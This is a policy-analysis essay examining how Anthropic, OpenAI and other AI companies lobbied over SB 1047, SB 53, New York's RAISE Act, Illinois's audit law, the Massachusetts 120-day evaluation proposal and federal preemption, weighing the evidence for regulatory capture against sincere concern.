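In a letter on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made all the changes it asked for. Its main complaint was that the state could sue a lab over an inadequate safety plan before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic said the science was too young for officials to know what a good plan contains, and that it had found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied it to a product. It proposed deterrence instead. Labs would write and publish whatever plan they liked, and if a defect in the plan led to a catastrophe, the lab would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

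The bill's main committee amendments came on 15 August. This is how Anthropic's principal requests fared in the final text:

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Allow lawsuits before any harm only over missing plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Partly granted: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek a court order to enforce any clause |
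| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator | Granted, though a new board and an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Make the quality of a lab's plan a factor in deciding whether it took reasonable care | Granted |
| Remove a clause on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Granted |
| Remove references to perjury | Granted |
| Remove identity checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing | Refused |
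| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of the lab's plan or lies about it | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Remove a catch-all category of critical harm | Refused |

Dario Amodei sent Newsom a second letter on 21 August, describing the amended bill as halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, adding, "However, we are not certain of this". It also said that labs like itself could manage the burden and that the bill largely exempted smaller companies, which contradicted what the trade groups were telling Newsom.

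Amodei's remark about not legislating "too prescriptively, too early" comes from the letter's list of the bill's benefits. Yew and Judge cite it as an example of safety language that works against regulation, but Amodei went on to say that the immaturity of the science was also a reason to push companies to invest in it, and that the bill would do so.

Safety advocates were unhappy with Anthropic's July letter. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, compared its proposal to banning the US drug regulator from requiring clinical trials. A researcher at a leading AI company told The Nation (2024) that colleagues who worked on safety seemed to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". The most careful criticism, a LessWrong post titled *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, went through the requests one by one and concluded that ending pre-harm enforcement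 would remove the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes. But the post also expressed uncertainty about whether the bill would do more good than harm, and agreed with Anthropic that the clause on uniform prices should be removed.

A commenter on the post explained why deterrence might fail. Suppose a lab worth $5 billion causes $1 billion of damage. It can pay in full, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a good reason to be careful. If it causes $400 billion of damage, it can pay at most

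5 / 400 = 1.25%

of the bill before it goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest. Liability therefore deters least when the disaster is largest, which is why governments penalise nuclear plants for unsafe practices without waiting for an accident. The labs have since become much richer, but a lab that had just caused a catastrophe would quickly lose much of its value, and no lab could compensate anyone for human extinction.

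The amended bill was weaker but still had its sponsors' support. The Nation reported that Wiener had been reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred, but was positive about most of Anthropic's other proposals. He later called the changes "very reasonable", according to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* presented them as Wiener's response to several parties, including Anthropic.

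Anthropic's conduct fits the bias claim best. It wanted the law to require safety plans, which it already had, and it wanted fewer deadlines, inspections and leaks. Its offer to accept liability for catastrophes was a real concession, but a lab that expects to avoid catastrophes would expect liability to cost less than annual audits. The August letter counts in Anthropic's favour, because a lab that wanted the bill to fail could have stayed silent and let others defeat it. However, the LessWrong post *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* complained that the company had recently joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Companies join trade groups for many reasons, but Anthropic's fees helped pay for lobbying against a bill that it thought would probably do good.

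### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most specific accusation of self-interest concerned a safety group. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm helped draft the bill. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for testing the security of AI models. On 19 July 2024, three days after Gray Swan's public launch, Sanjana Friedman of Pirate Wires (2024) wrote that its products seemed suited to supplying the audit data the bill would require, and that this could be a significant conflict of interest.

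The question was fair, because the bill would have forced every covered lab to hire an auditor, and a lab preparing for an audit might well pay for testing tools. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on the bill and would never become a compliance auditor. It also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

Hendrycks divested only after the story appeared, so the divestment isn't evidence of what he would have done if nobody had noticed. But he did it five weeks before the legislature passed the bill. Anyone who had helped write SB 1047 to enrich Gray Swan would have been giving up the reward just as the plan was about to work. The reward was also fairly small, since the bill would at first have covered only a handful of labs.

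Hendrycks had other ties to the industry. Goldman (2024) reports in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that he advised xAI for $1 a year and no shares, and later advised Scale AI, which labels training data, for $12 a year. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post based on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters, originally said he had given away about $20 million in shares. A correction explains that his Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and that the $20 million was xAI stock that Hendrycks says he turned down. If he did, that is much stronger evidence of his sincerity than the divestment, but it rests on his word. He could still have been biased towards xAI without owning shares in it.

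### The case against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz set out the startups' case at length in a letter of 2 August. The firm, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even young startups were raising more than that. This confuses the money a company raises with the cost of the computing for a single model, which is what the bill counted. The firm also predicted that the bill's other threshold, 10^26 computing operations, would soon catch ordinary companies, just as the export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s would have caught today's phones. That is a good argument against a fixed limit on computing power alone, but a model also had to cost more than $100 million, so as computing became cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually have fallen outside the bill. A state agency could change the limit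 on operations from 2027 but could not lower the cost limit.

The version of the bill that Andreessen Horowitz criticised required company officers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and the firm feared that officers could face criminal charges over honest judgments about unlikely disasters. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that some venture capital firms went further and spread a rumour that the bill would send startup founders to jail, which the Brookings Institution called a misrepresentation. The August amendments removed the perjury clause. The trade groups still opposed the bill, and CCIA (2024), which represents Google, Meta and Amazon, warned that its effects went "far beyond 'Big Tech'".

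Y Combinator said the bill could "undermine competition", according to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). It and Andreessen Horowitz relied partly on the familiar argument that fixed legal costs are harder on small firms. For startups below the threshold those direct costs would have been zero, so the better argument was about open models, and it works like this:

1. A lab that publishes a model's weights can't control what other people do with them.
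2. The bill made the lab take reasonable care that cheaply modified copies of its model would not cause critical harm either.
3. A lab such as Meta might therefore decide that publishing its largest models was too risky.
4. Startups that can't afford to train a large model would then have to rent one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

The bill would create a barrier to entry even though it exempted every startup the barrier would affect. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained the danger to startups, and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, warned of greater "reliance on proprietary systems". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the goal of responsible development but asked for changes to protect open-source work. Mozilla feared that the bill would help a few large companies close off AI as they had closed off much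 of the internet, according to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*. Mozilla had much less reason than Meta or Andreessen Horowitz to disguise a commercial objection as concern for the public interest.

The amendments didn't fully address the open-model argument. The final text required a shutdown switch only for copies the developer controlled, and excused harms from information that people could easily find elsewhere. But developers still had a duty of care over modified copies. Supporters could reply that if an open model could help someone kill thousands of people, the law should discourage its release. So the disagreement was mostly about how likely such a model was. NetChoice (2024), another trade group, called the harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". That was a defensible description of the evidence in August 2024, though OpenAI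 warned about biological threats only six months later.

Several well-known academics also opposed the bill. Mozilla (2024) named Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, among those worried about its effect on startups and open source. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, and members of Congress cited her article. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that neither Fortune nor the politicians mentioned her billion-dollar AI startup, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Li's financial stake doesn't refute her argument, just as Hendrycks's didn't refute his, but people who thought he should disclose his stake should have thought the same about her.

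Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned in a letter that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In a second letter, to the speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the bill was premature and duplicated federal work, and the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". Andreessen Horowitz added that the bill might unconstitutionally burden trade between states, and that making weapons of mass destruction is already a crime. The existing laws punish attackers but do not require a lab to check beforehand whether its model would help one.

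### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In a passage of his veto message quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He then convened a group of experts to advise on rules, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the group's work led to SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025.

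Newsom's reason for vetoing the bill was that it left out small models, whereas the startups had wanted a guarantee that it would never cover them. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone sincerely holds Newsom's view. That is too harsh, because some specialised biology models may be dangerous even when small, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a reporting threshold for them a thousand times lower than the one for general models. But this is a reason to add dangerous small models to the bill, and Newsom did not propose a version that included them.

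The blog post suggests that Newsom was repaying donors. It names Ron Conway, an investor who had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this shows a motive and an opportunity but does not prove capture, because it does not show that Conway changed Newsom's mind. If donors did decide the matter, industry used its influence to stop a rule, as in many of the cases Birhane and colleagues counted.

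### Why the labs fought a bill that was supposed to protect them

OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047. They would have had reason to support it if they had expected it to shut out their competitors. Anthropic gave the bill only lukewarm approval, after winning about half of what it wanted. xAI, the only lab whose founder clearly supported the bill, was barely a year old. Companies can misjudge their interests, but it is unlikely that three large, well-advised companies all failed to see that the bill would benefit them financially.

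Share prices offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. Astral Codex Ten notes that on the first trading day after the veto, four large technology stocks, including Alphabet and Microsoft, rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the market. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have moved prices by about a third of the bill's full effect. If investors had thought the bill would protect Alphabet and Microsoft from competition, those shares should have fallen, and if they had thought it would cripple the industry, the shares should have risen sharply. Ordinary daily movements could easily hide a small effect in either direction.

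OpenAI's letter lists the federal bills the company supported, and none would have kept a competitor out. One would have strengthened the government's AI Safety Institute, another would have paid for education in AI, and a third would have given researchers access to computing power and data, making it slightly easier for new competitors to emerge. A defender of the capture charge could argue that the labs wanted a different barrier, but the list doesn't support this, as it includes nothing like the federal licence that Altman described in 2023.

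The labs may also have expected federal rules and wanted to avoid complying with fifty different state laws. There is a real case for federal rules, since federal agencies know far more about weapons than California's do. But Fortune had reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after the election, and Amodei told Newsom that he feared Congress would not act in time. A company that opposed a state bill in favour of a federal law in August 2024 was in practice choosing to have no law for some time, and OpenAI must have known this, whatever its motive.

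The labs may have objected in good faith, and for some objections they probably did. Mozilla and the LessWrong author shared some of the labs' concerns without sharing their interests, and the uniform-pricing clause had little to do with safety. Still, almost all the changes the labs sought would have loosened California's oversight of them. Anthropic asked for more time, fewer inspectors and narrower protection for whistleblowers, and OpenAI wanted regulation left to the federal government. A lab that objected only because the bill was badly designed should also have found places where it was too weak. For example, penalties began at a tenth of a model's computing cost, but neither company asked for higher ones in its letters.

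## State safety laws of 2025 and 2026: California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators in several states tried again with bills that required less of the labs. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has added a yearly outside audit. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to go much further by having outside experts judge every few months how dangerous the models are. The measures range from light to fairly strict, so a lab's position on each roughly shows how much regulation it will support.

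| Measure | Whom it binds | Main duties | Maximum fine | Labs' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted compliance with other frameworks to count instead. Meta called it a step in the right direction once it had passed |
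| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | Publish a safety plan, hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, report incidents within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised it. Trade groups representing Google and Meta opposed it |
| New York RAISE Act, after the governor's changes | As in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, register with a new state office and help pay for it | $1 million, then $3 million | OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it |
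| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | As in California and New York | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit of whether the lab follows its own framework | Civil fines | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Trade groups opposed it, including one that represents Google and Meta |
| Massachusetts Section 164, not yet law | As in California | Similar duties and a yearly audit, plus an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days | $1 million, then $3 million | Anthropic supports it. OpenAI and Google oppose it |

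In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three enacted laws. He argues that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's request for a safe harbour

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Wiener left out the parts of SB 1047 that the labs had fought hardest, including the shutdown switch and the duty to hold back dangerous models. A floor analysis for the California Legislature lists three sponsors, none of them a lab: Economic Security California Action, the Secure AI Project and Encode, a youth-led group that OpenAI subpoenaed that summer.

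Committees weakened the bill further before it passed. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay attacking OpenAI's lobbying, records that amendments in late August raised the threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030. The remaining provisions mostly required developers to publish information, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the leading companies already published some of it in their voluntary safety policies.

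OpenAI still wanted a way around it. On 11 August Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom that following "established international and federal frameworks" should count as complying with state law. He meant the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI had said it would sign, and OpenAI's agreement to let a US government centre test its models for national security risks.

*The Safe Harbor Trap* distinguishes harmonising two sets of rules from substituting one for the other. Harmonised rules share definitions and paperwork, but each government can still enforce its own. OpenAI's proposal would have left California with nothing to enforce. SB 53 requires labs to publish their plans, whereas the federal tests were voluntary and their results could stay secret, and under the EU code labs mainly give information to regulators and customers. The essay is a little unfair to dismiss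 the code as voluntary, since the AI Act behind it is binding. But European enforcement of that Act would not have given Californians the same public documents.

Lehane had a reasonable point about duplication, and legislators have since accepted a narrow version of it. In New York, a developer can follow an approved federal standard for reporting incidents, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The Massachusetts proposal has a similar clause, which covers only incident reporting and requires the federal rule to be at least as strict. Breaking the federal rule would also break the state law. These provisions should satisfy a company that objected only to duplicate reporting.

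Lehane also warned that a badly designed liability regime "would only serve to entrench large, incumbent companies". OpenAI was the best-known incumbent, so if it had expected SB 53 to entrench it, it would have had a commercial reason to welcome the bill. OpenAI more likely disbelieved this argument than lobbied against its own interests, since the bill already exempted small companies from its main duties.

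Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, after amendments had removed the audit. It said that the bill would legally require practices it and other labs already followed, and that without such a law competition might tempt labs to cut back on safety and disclosure. The endorsement is only slight evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic already knew exactly how little the bill required. The best evidence of its sincerity is the political harm it suffered when the White House attacked it over SB 53 that October.

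California may soon add requirements. Reason's *California wants to write America's AI rules* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom's expert panel had two months to consider new rules, including "kill switches". SB 1047 would have required something very similar two years earlier. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

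### How New York's law came to resemble California's

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, wrote the RAISE Act. The version passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the main idea of SB 1047.

Clark said that month that Anthropic had not taken an official position, but he thought the definition of a safety incident was too broad and 72 hours was too little time to report one, so labs would send the state many trivial reports. He also worried that fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations would be a real risk to smaller companies. Bores told TechCrunch (*New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*) that the bill's burden was relatively light and gave companies no economic reason to keep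 their models out of New York.

Clark's concern for smaller companies was partly misplaced, because the bill covered only developers that had spent $100 million on computing. But it was justified for a startup that had raised a lot of money and trained a very large model but had hardly any sales, since a $10 million fine would be serious for that company and trivial for Google. If Anthropic had wanted an entry barrier, its head of policy would not have complained about the feature most likely to create one. However, his other complaints were about duties that would also have applied to Anthropic, and they closely resemble the company's requests on SB 1047.

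Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* says it brought New York into line with California, after the two states had differed over definitions, duties and penalties. The text published by the New York State Senate shows that the amendment replaced the whole article the legislature had passed. It removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

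New York's law kept some differences from California's. Developers must still report incidents within 72 hours. They must also file disclosure statements every two years and pay a share of the cost of a new oversight office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can add rules on reporting and publication, so the law could become stricter without another vote. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered the outcome good news for companies worried about a patchwork of state laws, because New York had chosen to match California's rules.

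NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* blames "heavy industry influence" for the RAISE Act's loss of an audit requirement that it says New York had initially passed. MultiState says an earlier amendment had already removed the audits. Either way, the law moved a long way toward what the trade groups wanted while they were lobbying against it. Proving capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard would still require evidence that the lobbying changed Hochul's mind, since she might have preferred to match California anyway. Weak capture is the most likely verdict, because the final law still requires more than New York did before.

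Whatever influence industry had, it made the law less strict for everyone. The change of threshold even helped some newcomers. The first version would have covered a startup that spent $300 million on computing and had no revenue, but the second exempts it from the main duties.

### OpenAI endorses an audit in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026) interprets the law as the third part of a coordinated set, along with California's transparency rules and New York's oversight office.

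Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a lab has followed its own safety framework. A published promise is worth little if nobody can tell whether the company keeps it. "We're in a situation where the AI companies grade their own homework," Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. But the lab still writes the framework, so it can pass the audit with a dangerous model if the framework is vague or its danger thresholds are too high.

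NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA opposed the Illinois bill. They argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. NYU Stern considers this a weak argument. The argument is weaker in Illinois than it would be elsewhere, because an auditor doesn't need an agreed standard of safety to check whether a company ran the tests it said it would run.

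OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which the previous summer had wanted compliance with other rules to count as compliance with California's law. Lehane told WIRED that OpenAI's policy was now to get a series of similar state laws passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law that would adopt the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, and then override state laws.

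OpenAI may have accepted the Illinois law out of self-interest rather than a change of heart. It already had to comply with California's law and would soon have to comply with New York's, so a similar law in Illinois added little except the audit. If Congress is going to copy the states, a lab would also want the states to agree on rules it can accept. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the state laws could become a national standard in practice even if Congress does nothing. Still, OpenAI accepted an audit that other companies' trade groups were fighting, which is hard to explain if it resists every real rule.

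CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the strictest state proposals have failed while the moderate ones have become law. This limits what a count of a lab's endorsements can show, because most of the bills have already lost the parts that labs dislike most by the time an endorsement matters.

### What a $500 million threshold does to the entry-barrier claim

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* would require safety frameworks, audits and evaluations only from "large frontier developers", which counts against the usual objection that all these laws favour big companies. The bill defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large one must also have, together with its affiliates, "annual gross revenues greater than $500,000,000".

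Suppose that each evaluation costs $4 million and the yearly audit costs $3 million. (Both figures are invented, since nobody has yet bought an evaluation under this law.) A lab needs at least three evaluations a year, so the yearly bill is

3 × $4 million + $3 million = $15 million.

The leader in the table below has the $65 billion in yearly revenue that Anthropic was running at in August 2026.

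| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost under the bill | Share of revenue | Share if the bill had no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $50 million | $0 | 0% | 30% |
| Firm just above the threshold | $501 million | $15 million | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Market leader | $65 billion | $15 million | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The entry-barrier claim would be right without the threshold, but because of it the startup pays nothing towards audits and evaluations. A company with $501 million in revenue has the best grounds for complaint, because its burden is about 130 times as heavy as the leader's, relative to its size.

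That company also faces a sudden jump in costs. At $499 million it owes nothing, and $2 million more in sales brings a $15 million bill. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another

$15 million / 0.20 = $75 million

in sales before it is as well off as it was below the line. A slow-growing firm might decide to stay small. But a firm whose sales double every year would grow by the necessary 15% in less than three months, and an AI company that hopes to catch up with the leaders has to grow at least that fast.

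A startup that trains a very large model but falls below the threshold must still publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Most developers already do this. The startup must also report serious incidents within 15 days and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The clause on fines applies only to large developers.

Defining large developers by revenue produces some odd results. A supermarket chain that trained a very large model would immediately count as a large developer, while a lab that spent billions on research before selling anything would not. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. In the Massachusetts House, Representative Cusack proposed a different test in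 *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which would have counted companies with more than $500 million in revenue from AI or more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research. This test was better aimed at the danger because it would have excluded the supermarket and included the lab, but it was also harder on a well-funded newcomer.

Compliance costs are less worrying than a licensing agency like the one Altman proposed in 2023, and none of these four measures requires a licence to build or release a model. A newcomer in Massachusetts might struggle to find a qualified evaluator, since there are few and even METR is small. The bill would have the attorney general support new evaluators, but if the legislature doesn't fund this, the established labs will have an advantage in hiring the few that exist.

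### Massachusetts and the 120-day evaluation

An amendment by Senator Rush, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added the strictest part of the proposal. It would work like this:

1. At least every 180 days, a large developer publishes a report on the catastrophic risks of its models. The report must include any model that only its own staff use, if that model is much more capable than those it has released.
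2. Within 30 days of each report, and at least every 120 days, the developer has an outside organisation evaluate every type of catastrophic risk.
3. The evaluators get unredacted documents, answers to their questions and access to the developer's most capable models.
4. They assess the danger themselves, including how well the models can automate AI research, and they state whether they disagree with the developer's own report.
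5. They publish their findings within 30 days of delivering them. The developer can have passages removed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Illinois's yearly compliance audit checks whether a lab did what it promised, while evaluators in Massachusetts would test whether its models could help kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whatever the lab had promised. The state could not use the findings to halt development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*), so it would have to rely mostly on publicity to influence labs.

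The evaluators must not depend on the lab financially, yet the lab may pay them at market rates if no other money is available. These rules are hard to reconcile, because an organisation that earns most of its income from three or four labs depends on them in practice. The amendment forbids any link between payment and results, requires evaluators to disclose their funding to the attorney general, and directs the attorney general to arrange government or pooled funding if the legislature provides for it. METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, would avoid the problem, but a consultancy might not.

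The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the labs split over the proposal. Anthropic calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. OpenAI wants Massachusetts to follow Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, said that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months.

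OpenAI makes a more serious argument about cybersecurity, which is that frequent reviews would slow the release of models that could protect people against the dangers lawmakers fear. Defenders do need good models quickly, because attackers also use AI to find weaknesses in software, and a month's delay could leave hospitals or power companies exposed.

Rush's amendment doesn't make a lab wait for an evaluation before it releases a model, because the evaluations are scheduled by date rather than tied to releases. A lab could release a defensive model the day after an evaluation began, as long as it published the usual report on the model at the same time. Delay could still arise indirectly, if the lab's safety staff were busy answering evaluators' questions, or if managers didn't want to launch a product just before a critical report about it came out. Answering questions would take up a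 modest amount of staff time for a company of OpenAI's size. Much of the amendment's purpose is to make managers think twice about releasing a model that outsiders consider dangerous.

Evaluating models this often is easier to defend than Fowler's comparison with cars suggests. Cars change little from year to year, but the leading labs each release several major models a year, so a yearly check would miss some of them. It is uncertain whether 120 days is the right interval. Cusack's House version allowed 180 days, which would have matched the schedule for the labs' own risk reports and cost about a third less.

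The proposal may well fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. It is part of a large economic development bill, which the Senate passed on 23 July with measures on housing and cryptocurrency kiosks (Massachusetts Senate, *Economic Development Bill*, 2026). The House had passed its own version, 148 to 2, without any rules for the largest models. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that a committee of three senators and three representatives has had the bill since 30 July and was still negotiating on 3 December. Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of the six. The bill dies unless both chambers approve a common text by the end of the session on 5 January 2027. Governor Maura Healey, whose original proposal did not include the AI rules, would also have to sign it.

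Anthropic and its staff have some influence in the state. Its employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while lawmakers were considering the rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). In October, Finegold spoke at an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop. He argued that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should act in the meantime (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). The donations came from individuals, and the total is small for a company whose staff have pledged about $20 billion in shares to charity. Neither the donations nor the event shows that Anthropic bought the bill, though critics would be right to ask which legislators received the money.

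### Is Anthropic trying to raise its rivals' costs?

Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal is better evidence of sincere concern about AI than its support for SB 53, because the proposal would require much more. Outsiders would examine Anthropic's most capable models three times a year and publish their assessments. A lab that sincerely feared AI would probably want this for itself and its competitors.

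The same support also fits a commercial strategy called raising rivals' costs, which the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and lets METR examine its work, so the law would require fairly little new from it, while OpenAI and Google might have to change more. Unlike the usual entry-barrier argument, this explanation is consistent with the $500 million threshold, because OpenAI and Google are far above it.

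The direct costs are too small to make this a good strategy. An extra $15 million a year would not change the price of a large lab's products or the number of models it trains. A rival could even refuse to comply. Rush's amendment did not add failure to hire an evaluator to the list of offences that bring a fine. If a court nevertheless treated each of three missed evaluations as a violation, the fines would come to at most

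$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million,

which is less than the $12 million that the evaluations would cost in the example above.

Delay would hurt rivals much more than the cost of compliance. If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, a month's delay would cost about $420 million, or 28 times the yearly cost of compliance. But the bill doesn't order any delay, and a delay would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. A more plausible commercial motive is reputation. Anthropic sells itself as the careful lab, and regular public reports showing that its competitors were riskier would be good advertising. The public has little reason to worry about Anthropic gaining an advantage by being safer than its rivals, unless it could influence how the evaluators measured risk.

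The bias claim also fits the evidence well, since Anthropic in Massachusetts and OpenAI in Illinois both backed duties close to what they already do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere lab in Anthropic's position would have a 60% chance of supporting the Massachusetts proposal, and a lab that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would have a 40% chance. Anthropic's support would then favor sincerity by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to 60% for someone who began undecided between the two.

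Anthropic's requests to the six negotiators would be better evidence of its motives, as its letters were in 2024. A lab trying to burden its rivals would give up the clauses that hurt it most, such as access to unreleased models, and insist on the ones its rivals found hardest to meet. If it sincerely cared about safety, it would defend the clauses that reduce risk, even those that embarrassed it. Internal messages would be even more revealing if they showed executives estimating what the rules would cost OpenAI.

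Anthropic's support for a rule that would cost it more than its competitors would also be useful evidence. One possible rule would require labs to finish an outside evaluation before releasing any model more capable than those already on the market. The leading lab would lose the most sales under that rule, so its support would be a costly signal, while support from a lab in third place would prove very little.

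A third test is whether Anthropic keeps supporting evaluations after they go badly. It praised the Massachusetts proposal in the summer. METR published its critical review in October, so the company now knows from experience that a public evaluation can go against it. If Anthropic is still pressing for the 120-day rule when the session ends in January, reputation will be a less convincing explanation of its motives, but if it has quietly lost interest, the critics' case will be stronger.

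## Federal preemption and the money spent on the 2026 elections

Congress can override state AI safety laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is known as preemption. In 2025 most of the AI industry wanted it to do so, but the Senate refused that July. The next month a group of investors and OpenAI's president launched a fund to help elect a friendlier Congress. Supporters of regulation soon launched a rival fund, and Anthropic's chief executive gave it $1 million.

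### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Congress had often replaced state rules with national ones, as it did for trucking in 1994, but Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* points out that it had almost never cancelled state rules without replacing them.

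The companies had already stated their policy preferences in comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The table combines Obsolete's comparison of those comments with what each organisation did once the moratorium was before Congress.

| Who | What they are | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lab | Asked for preemption, with a federal framework that was "purely voluntary" |
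| Google | Lab | Asked for preemption and a national framework for the most capable models |
| Meta | Lab | Asked for preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda; a group it funds bought advertising for the moratorium |
| Anthropic | Lab | Did not ask for preemption; Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium |
| Microsoft | Large technology company | Did not ask for preemption at first, then backed the moratorium |
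| Andreessen Horowitz | Investor | Asked for a federal law to override state limits on developing models |
| TechNet | Trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic | Proposed a moratorium on state laws about the most capable models until national standards exist |
| INCOMPAS and the US Chamber of Commerce | Trade groups | Supported the moratorium |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety group | Lobbied against it |

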